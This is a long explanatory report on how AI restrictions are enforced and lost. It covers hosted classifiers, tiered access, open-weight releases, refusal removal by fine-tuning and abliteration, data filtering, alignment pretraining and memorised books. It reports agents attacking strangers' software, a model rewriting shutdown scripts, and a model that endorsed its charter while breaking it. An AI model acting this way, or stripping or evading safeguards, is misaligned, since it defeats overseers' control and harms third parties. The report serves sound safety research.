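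OpenAI runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. This review is useful only if the user understands the action and has time to think about it. Someone who has to approve 200 commands a day will probably stop reading them. Operators can reduce this risk by asking for approval only when an action is expensive, public or hard to undo.

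### Different limits for different users

The operator of a hosted system can apply different restrictions to different users. In June 2026, Anthropic sold the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with all its safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run important infrastructure. They got access through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs in collaboration with the US government.

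Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories. The table shows how it intended Fable 5's classifiers to treat them.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network during an authorised test, turning a flaw into a working attack | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
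| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Correcting faults, installing updates, analysing malicious software | Allow, apart from mistakes by the classifiers |

Tiered access makes the most difference for high-risk dual use. When a bank hires a security company to break into its network, the security company does many of the same things a criminal would, and only the bank's permission makes the work legitimate. An AI company that vets its customers can check for that permission.

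The tiers produced a large difference in ability. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 at turning flaws into working attacks, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers passed the tasks to that model. Anthropic also planned a programme that would let biologists use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its computer-security ones. This resembles the removable modules described earlier, except that the sensitive knowledge remains in the model that serves the public, so anyone who defeats the safeguards can get all of it.

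Vetting shifts the risk to a smaller group. An employee of a trusted organisation may still misuse the access, or someone may steal a login. Removing a classifier for trusted users may also remove protection against the model's own actions. AISI was a trusted, well-intentioned tester, but its agents attacked strangers' software while the classifiers were off. Trusted users therefore still need sandboxes, limited permissions and monitoring.

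### Who sets the limits

The developer usually sets the basic rules, and some developers publish them in a model specification, which describes how a model should behave. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, about 23,000 words long, in January 2026. That constitution is different from the lists of rules behind Anthropic's classifiers. Staff can use a specification to write training examples and judge the model's answers. Outsiders can use it to tell whether the developer intended an unwanted answer or the model made a mistake. But a specification cannot by itself stop a model from breaking the rules.

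Business customers add their own limits. The retailer with the customer-service assistant can write instructions that the model receives before every conversation, such as "discuss only orders and returns". It can also let the assistant look up orders but not issue refunds. An instruction is quick to change, but a persistent shopper may talk the model out of following it. The limit on refunds is more reliable because the payment software enforces it.

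Regulators can restrict a system too. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several cars had entered a closed construction area, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company knew of no resulting collisions or injuries. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

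In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is a strong argument against banning the cars. But an average over so many miles gives little information about rare situations such as a closed freeway, where a mistake at high speed could kill several people. California's restriction covered the place where the cars had failed and left the rest of the service alone. It was also fairly easy to apply, because Waymo controls where its cars may go and could comply without first correcting the driving software.

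A provider may also want to restrict how a government customer uses its models. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. On 26 February, Dario Amodei refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

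The department held that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the armed forces may do. This argument has some force, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a company. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible, such as combining scattered, legally available records into a detailed picture of someone's life. A company can also normally choose what it sells and on what terms. In practice, a provider may learn little about what happens on a classified military network, so a ban in the contract depends largely on the customer's cooperation and on whatever refusals the developer has trained into the model.

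### Refused work, stored conversations and lost access

Every safeguard of this kind sometimes blocks legitimate work. Anthropic's newest classifier design would have blocked only 0.05 per cent of requests, but dangerous requests are probably much rarer than that. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million requests are dangerous, and that the system catches 95 of them but also blocks 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones. It would then block about 5,000 harmless requests, which is 98 per cent of all the requests it blocks. These mistakes are also spread unevenly, since most users never ask about viruses, while a virologist may be refused several times a day.

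Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers strict enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The company calls this a safety margin. At launch the classifiers intervened in less than 5 per cent of sessions, but sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to delay the model until it had more precise classifiers. After the report from Amazon's researchers, the company added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also interrupted more ordinary programming work. According to Anthropic, the model's successor, Fable 5.1, blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, though it still blocked some.

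Reviewing conversations also means storing them. Anthropic keeps all requests and answers from Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including those from businesses that use the models through another company's service. It says it will not train models on this data, records every time an employee views it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns customers that safety monitoring is now close to potential government access. The vetted laboratory would have to accept its unpublished virus sequences remaining on someone else's computers for a month.

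Users of a hosted system also depend on decisions that they cannot influence. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their own users' nationality.

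## What happens to behavioural restrictions once weights are public

A provider uses its own servers and staff to enforce most of the restrictions on a hosted system. If the company behind the virology assistant publishes the weights, other people can run the assistant on computers the company does not control. Most of the restrictions then apply only if the person running it chooses to keep them.

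### Each restriction after publication

The company can still check accounts and review conversations on its own service, but it cannot see what happens on other people's computers. If it closes the account of a user who has asked about every stage of a dangerous process, that user can download the assistant and continue.

Developers sometimes publish safeguard classifiers with the weights, but a classifier is a separate program, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still finds these classifiers useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated users, and notes that other businesses can build them into their products.

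A downloaded copy of the model still refuses most of what it was trained to refuse until someone removes the refusals with further training.

Tool permissions, sandboxes, spending limits and human approval requirements are part of the software around the model, and whoever runs the model sets them. An electricity company that bases its coding agent on an open model can still stop the agent from changing the live billing program, but a criminal can give the same model an internet connection, stolen passwords and no spending limit.

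Licence terms still apply, but a developer has to enforce them in court, probably after the harm has happened. Some developers set hardly any conditions. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek publishes weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute them for almost any purpose.

### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

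Refusal training uses far fewer examples than pretraining. Like unlearning, it changes how a model responds but leaves the knowledge in the weights, so an attacker does not have to teach the model that knowledge. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can often undo post-training protections with little effort, though the amount varies.

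In *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), Adam Hadley, director of the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, cites an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion weights to about 1 per cent. Other researchers traced refusal in language models to a single pattern in the activations. This helps explain why people can also suppress refusals by editing the weights directly, without any training examples, a method called abliteration. The edit can damage other abilities and becomes harder as models grow, but researchers have demonstrated it on Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion weights.

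Studies cited by Casper and colleagues have found that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open model on thousands of requests for discharge letters, each paired with the finished letter. Training adjusts the weights to produce better letters but does nothing to preserve the refusals, which depend partly on the same weights. Every example also trains the model to comply with a request, which may make it more compliant in general. Because its staff never ask for anything dangerous, the hospital may not notice the change unless it tests the refusals again after fine-tuning.

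### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Developers of open models have often estimated the danger of a release by counting how many harmful requests the model refuses. This count is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do with the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for harm before the company published it. They assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

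The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general scientific ability. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in computer security. They compared these versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and three open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

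| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Troubleshooting laboratory procedures that are not online | Worse | Better than all three |
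| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

In the test with long answers, the version of the model that still had its refusals scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts, whose score OpenAI puts at about 20 per cent, so the zero did not measure what the model knew. But the fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

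Fine-tuning made little difference in computer security. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. None of the models, including o3, completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned versions stayed below the threshold for "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's own researchers had shown that fine-tuning could remove the refusals, so the company's case for publishing rested on the limits of the model's ability.

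The study is far more informative than a count of refusals, but the researchers did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Their training data was also limited, and they did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a real attacker might do better. The choice of o3 matters too, because OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted system, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach that threshold. If they do, a developer could not use the argument that justified publishing gpt-oss.

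Hadley wants every developer of a leading open model to try to remove the model's safeguards before release and to publish the result. He says he knows of no major release with such a test, but OpenAI's study of gpt-oss included one.

### Government and independent tests in 2026

The tests of 2026 mostly measured open models with their refusals intact. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer security, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved developing a working attack step by step, without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

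AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 and published their findings four days before Moonshot released the weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or break into a simulated company network. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over the network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. K3 already had few effective refusals on cyberattacks for users to remove, so the release mainly ended Moonshot's ability to monitor users and close their accounts.

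Hadley's organisation asked 27 models for help with terrorism, making each request once and without jailbreaks, and graded almost 2,500 answers. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the requests. Two open models whose safety training other people had removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of them. With their safeguards intact, open models were not always worse than hosted ones, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest alongside Claude. The sample of modified models is very small, and an answer that complies with a dangerous request may still be wrong. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's finding that refusals can disappear almost completely.

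Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the same model with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. The model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without the guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Jailbreaks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

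Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not alter its weights, so the unguarded results indicate how a downloaded copy might behave before anyone modifies it, not how dangerous someone could make it. The model also often recognised the shutdown tests as tests, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of its behaviour in ordinary use. The large difference between them is still good evidence that the guardrails had an effect. That effect matters to well-intentioned users too, because a business that downloads the model without adding safeguards loses some protection against the model's own actions.

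### Modified models in circulation

People have published thousands of text models with the refusals removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals and 8,164 redistributed copies. It also cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, who examined 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests, so removing refusals is evidently not always as thorough as in OpenAI's experiment. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which examines the use of these models in cybercrime, identifies 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, with an average of about 15,000 downloads each.

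These numbers show how easy the models are to get, but not how much harm they cause. Some people have good reasons to remove refusals. The search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 to answer political questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship, and published the result. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which attackers got practical help from AI, and links them to more than 70 deaths. But that total covers AI tools in general, so it cannot show how much modified open models added.

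The evidence of harm is much stronger for images. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) places 65 per cent of the 2025 videos in the most extreme legal category. In December 2025, its analysts found on a single hidden forum 202 models for making abuse material. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified victims.

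The number of videos that IWF finds depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so the true increase may have been smaller or larger. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* also points out that open video models became much more widely available in 2025. Abuse images are illegal and harmful as soon as a modified model generates them, whereas someone trying to make a biological weapon can get at most some of the knowledge from such a model and still needs materials and laboratory skill.

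### Who can still impose limits

A repository can remove a modified model or restrict access to it, but Hugging Face had marked only about 17 per cent of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* as violating its content policy. Sokhansanj found that the most active 5 per cent of producers had made 60 per cent of the modified models, so acting against fairly few accounts could have a large effect. However, redistributed copies would remain until the repository found them too.

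The original developer can publish a safer version that is good enough for people to switch to. AISI also suggests ways to trace a modified model back to its source, such as hidden marks in the weights. Someone with enough skill could remove the marks, but AISI compares them to fingerprints, which help investigators even though criminals can wear gloves.

Hosting and cloud companies have more control over large models than over small ones. Kimi K3 is so large that most people who want a version stripped of its refusals would need a company to run it for them or rent them the machines, and that company could turn them away. Hadley proposes requiring companies that run open models for others to investigate customers who use stripped models on a large scale. But a cloud company that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer is running, and a host in a country with weak rules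 could offer a stripped model to anyone. Small image models don't need a host. IWF notes that the add-on files offenders use to customise them are easy to share and work offline.

App stores can reject an app built on a modified model. Rejection protects people who would never install a model themselves and makes it harder for the developer to earn money. It doesn't affect websites or people who run the model directly.

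A legislature can also make the modified model itself illegal. When IWF published its report in early 2026, the British Parliament was close to passing a law against making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate child sexual abuse images. The United States had no federal law that explicitly did this. Such a law gives repositories and the police a clear reason to act before anyone has used the model. A similar law for text models without refusals would be harder to write, because researchers, investigators and many ordinary users have lawful uses for them.

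### Stricter limits than the developer's

People who run an open model can also restrict it more tightly than its developer did. A school could train a model to decline requests to write pupils' homework, and a bank could run one on a network with no internet connection. Customers of a hosted service can add filters and instructions, but they usually cannot examine the model's activations. A bank that has the weights could build a probe like Anthropic's to detect the behaviour it is worried about.

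Users have good reason to keep some of the developer's restrictions. When CAISI tried publicly available prompt injections on GLM-5.2, none of them made the model carry out the attacker's task. A company that lets the model read its e-mail wants this resistance, and an outside attacker who can only send messages to the model cannot retrain it to remove that resistance. Publication is therefore most damaging to restrictions that protect other people from the model's operator, while restrictions that protect the operator can survive if the operator knows how to maintain them.

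The vetted laboratory could run the published virology assistant without internet access, limit it to one project and keep a record of every answer. But a small laboratory with nobody to set up and check these safeguards might be safer with the hosted version.

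## How training data and trained behaviour affect each other

A company that filters dangerous virology out of its assistant's training data will probably also want the assistant to refuse questions about it, because a user could still paste in a paper, and a model without the knowledge may invent an answer. But refusal training works by example, and a model that has never read about a harm may be worse at recognising it. Experiments on this have given opposite results for offensive language and for technical subjects.

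### Toxic text

Developers often remove insults, threats and obscenity from pretraining data. To measure the effect, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on web text, leaving out documents that scored above a chosen level on Perspective API, which rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Stricter filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning on that task. The strictest filter, which kept 61 per cent of the data, also lowered scores on general question answering by 2.7 per cent on average, perhaps partly because the model had less to learn from. Removing the least toxic documents instead produced the models that were best at recognising toxic text.

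A model may be able to recognise insults without declining to write them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic training data makes good behaviour easier to train. They trained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of each model's data. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts the model's activations away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts about groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people.

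| Method used after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% of data from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had read 4chan started out more toxic and ended up less toxic with every method. Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction among the activations, and there are more concepts than there is room for, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

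entanglement of *i* = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all *j* ≠ *i*

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the two directions, each of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept overlaps with no other and 1 if it shares its direction completely with another. In a very small test network, a concept that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, but became less so as the researchers added examples. If a model's training data contains hardly any abuse, its direction for toxicity may overlap with, say, the one for informal speech, and suppressing the first would damage the second.

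The steering results are weaker than they look, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general text prediction more than the clean model's. On a second set of prompts, the two models were about equally toxic when steering had damaged their text prediction by the same amount. Training on pairs of answers gives better evidence, because on that second set it left the clean model with a toxicity of 29.7 and the 4chan model with 13.0, with almost no difference in general text prediction. The benefit levelled off or reversed once 4chan made up more than about 10 to 15 per cent of the data.

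The result for jailbreaks was similar but weaker. Without steering, an automated attack succeeded on about 80 per cent of harmful prompts for both models. Strong steering reduced this to 46 per cent for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 4chan model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested two models with 1.7 billion weights each, which another group had trained, one with toxic and harmful text and one without. They used few-shot prompts, which show a model several worked examples before the real question. When the examples paired harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model was considerably easier to prompt into giving harmful answers than the unfiltered one. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers.

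### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford found nearly the opposite with medicine. Their largest models had 1.8 billion weights and were trained on text with the medical parts filtered out. The researchers fine-tuned these models to refuse common health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training three times to reduce the effect of chance.

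The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Loss masking, which leaves the medical words in the model's input, led to slightly fewer medical refusals than no filtering. Document filtering worked badly because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering can therefore help or hinder refusal training on the same subject, depending on the method.

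Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing medical questions is easy for a model that has never seen medical words, because it only has to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. Toxic language is harder to recognise because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. The model has to judge how someone is using the words, and it learns to do that from examples. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and tendencies.

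The drawback of this shortcut is that the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, though they could tell medical words from other words almost as well as the unfiltered model could. A virology assistant trained this way might learn to refuse virology altogether, but it would probably have trouble answering questions about vaccines while refusing those about making a virus more dangerous, because it has to know something about both to tell them apart.

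Refusals remain useful even when the model has no dangerous knowledge. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models told a user that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A refusal would have been safer than a confident guess. These models were small, however, and the researchers trained them to refuse an entire subject, which is simpler than what a commercial assistant has to do.

### Filtering with circuit breaking

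Filtering removes knowledge, while circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes a subject. O'Brien and colleagues combined the two methods because each had failed in different tests.

Filtering gave some protection against few-shot prompts, in which the researchers included 16 solved biology questions, and circuit breaking gave more. Filtering did better on average than circuit breaking against an automated search for a string of text that would weaken the safeguards on any question. The combination resisted the few-shot prompts better than either safeguard alone and did about as well as before on the other prompts.

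Combining filtering with circuit breaking also protected the model better than filtering alone against an attack on its activations. O'Brien and colleagues calculated a disturbance that made the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to new ones. Against filtering alone, the attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but it failed on a harder test in which the model never sees the choices together. They suspect that the attack mostly made the model better at guessing.

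Combining filtering with circuit breaking resisted fine-tuning on biology papers at best slightly better than filtering alone, because fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking and nearly all the remaining resistance comes from filtering. The combination is therefore most useful for a hosted model, or for an open model whose users do not retrain it. As the open-book test showed, it can also stop a model from using a dangerous document in the prompt, until someone fine-tunes the model.

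### Why false biology failed

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on false biology papers, but this hardly slowed an attacker's fine-tuning. They had good reason to expect a larger effect, because Anthropic had earlier implanted false beliefs in a model by training it on invented documents.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two altered versions of each paper. The subtle version changed numbers and the names of organisms, genes and proteins in ways a non-expert would not notice. The crude version changed the text radically and kept returning to school-level cell biology.

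The false papers may have taught the models what a biology answer looks like. The researchers also suspect the method was flawed because Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors probably contradicted one another. If one paper gives a protein a false function and the next gives it a different one, the model has no consistent falsehood to learn. In a similar attempt, the team trained the 1.7-billion-weight models to respond to harmful requests with answers that complied but were useless, which was also largely ineffective.

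### Adding examples of good conduct

Invented documents have worked better for teaching models how to behave. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI systems, including science fiction about machines that deceive or attack people. A model that learns from this text how AI systems are likely to behave may behave that way itself. Alignment pretraining tries to counter this by adding text in which AI systems behave well.

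Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea with models of 6.9 billion weights, using the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. In each question, an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, the system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, language models then wrote thousands of news articles, research papers and stories about AI systems in similar situations. These made up about 1 per cent of the training data. The remaining questions, which had no matching documents, tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

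| Training data | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Many of the added documents describe a system that considers a harmful action and explains why it won't take it, so the model still learns what the harmful action is. As with toxic language, knowing about bad conduct seems to help a model avoid it, at least when the text also shows what to do instead.

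The effect survived ordinary fine-tuning. All the models were fine-tuned on the same conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about AI behaving badly also did better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure may have made bad conduct easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan data.

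A developer can use this method without retraining a model from scratch. When the researchers added the documents only in the last 1 per cent of training, with about a tenth as many tokens of invented text, the model made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2 per cent when they spread the documents throughout training. The added documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. They did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

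*Deep Ignorance* measured what models know, whereas these questions measure which of two written options a model prefers. A model that picks the right option may still act differently when it has tools and a difficult task. The researchers also trained each version only once.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) extends this idea by adding first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Later training on conversations teaches the assistant to adopt the character these reflections express.

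### When later training points the other way

Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning did not reward the behaviour that the documents warned against. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models with up to 110 billion weights to examine what happens when some of the fine-tuning does reward that behaviour. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

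They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter tells it to choose fairly, for example by preferring a qualified crew that has had fewer voyages that year. A dispatcher could instead choose the cheapest crew. The experiment with the largest model had three steps:

1. The researchers trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter.
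2. They fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive.
3. They gave it new assignments in which the two motives led to different crews.

The model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the second step, but changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, so that the dispatcher broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. But in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

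The documents also helped, to a limited extent, with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The researchers left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The largest model followed those two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone applying them.

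The documents' effect also depends on the kind of training that follows. In a separate model, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned from examples, but by only 8 when it learned by trial and reward without writing out its reasoning. A version that did write out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Results from the large companies also disagree. Baines and colleagues cite an OpenAI study from March 2026 in which the effects of midtraining mostly disappeared once the models had learned to reason, and an Anthropic study from May 2026 in which those effects survived training by reward. Companies may have better methods than the public ones Baines and colleagues used, and the dispatcher's world is much simpler than real work. But commercial fine-tuning data contains millions of examples, so a few probably reward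 the wrong thing.

Someone could deliberately fine-tune a published model on the contrary examples. Neither group tested that attack on a finished assistant, but good conduct learned from documents seems closer to a trained refusal than to missing knowledge in how easily fine-tuning can undo it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lagged after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology, whereas 164 examples reversed the dispatcher's priorities.

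### Classifiers need the removed text

A safeguard classifier and the classifier that filters the pretraining data both have to recognise dangerous material, so the company must train them on the kind of text that it keeps from the main model. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest a similar arrangement for toxic language, with one model for writing and another, trained on more toxic text, for moderation.

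Rathi and Radford's most accurate classifier used small language models trained on equal parts medical papers and educational web pages. The medical papers made little difference to its accuracy, but the web pages also contained medicine. The researchers used much more capable models to label the examples. A company building the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to label its examples, so it would have to use people or an older model trained on the subject.

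The company might use a probe instead of a separate classifier, to detect harmful conversations from the main model's activations. But filtering limits what a probe can distinguish. The filtered models could recognise medicine but not reliably distinguish its branches, so a probe in a filtered virology assistant could probably detect that a question was about viruses, but might not tell a vaccine designer's question from an attacker's.

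Filtering can also help a classifier by giving it more text to examine. Rathi and Radford point out that a capable model without the filtered knowledge would have to reason at length to work out a dangerous answer. The classifier benefits only if the model writes that reasoning down.

The company also has to protect the material it removed. An attacker would need a sorted collection of dangerous papers to restore the missing knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the documents they had filtered out. An attacker could also run the classifier on papers from the internet to find the ones worth training on. If the company publishes the assistant's weights, it therefore has a reason to keep its most precise classifier private, although other businesses that host the assistant would then have to build their own.

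## Copyright and personal data under the three restrictions

Developers also restrict data because it belongs to other people or describes them. A novelist may object when a company copies her book for training, and a private citizen may object when a model repeats his address. Publishing the weights affects these restrictions much as it affects restrictions on dangerous knowledge. However, a copy of a novel in the weights may infringe copyright even if nobody ever reads it, whereas dangerous knowledge does harm only if someone uses it.

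### Memorised books

A language model mostly learns general patterns, but it can also store particular passages closely enough to reproduce them. Researchers call this memorisation, and call it extraction when someone gets the model to output the stored text. A model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in its training data.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books they could extract from 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. The researchers picked half of the sample at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested each book in four steps:

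1. Take a passage of 100 tokens and give the model the first 50.
2. Calculate the probability that the model continues with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens: p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.
3. Count the passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1 per cent, which means about one success in a thousand attempts.
4. Move ten characters forward and repeat, until the end of the book.

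The threshold in step 3 is strict. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent would complete the passage only 0.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained, and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations.

The table shows how much of two novels lies in passages that a model would complete correctly at least once in 100 attempts. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is one of the authors who sued Meta.

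| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. At the lower threshold of one success in a thousand, the figure for Llama 3.1 and *Harry Potter* rises to about 96 per cent. Yet the same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, so an average is a poor guide to how much of any particular book a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues could extract 49 per cent of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1, but only 4 to 6 per cent from DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size.

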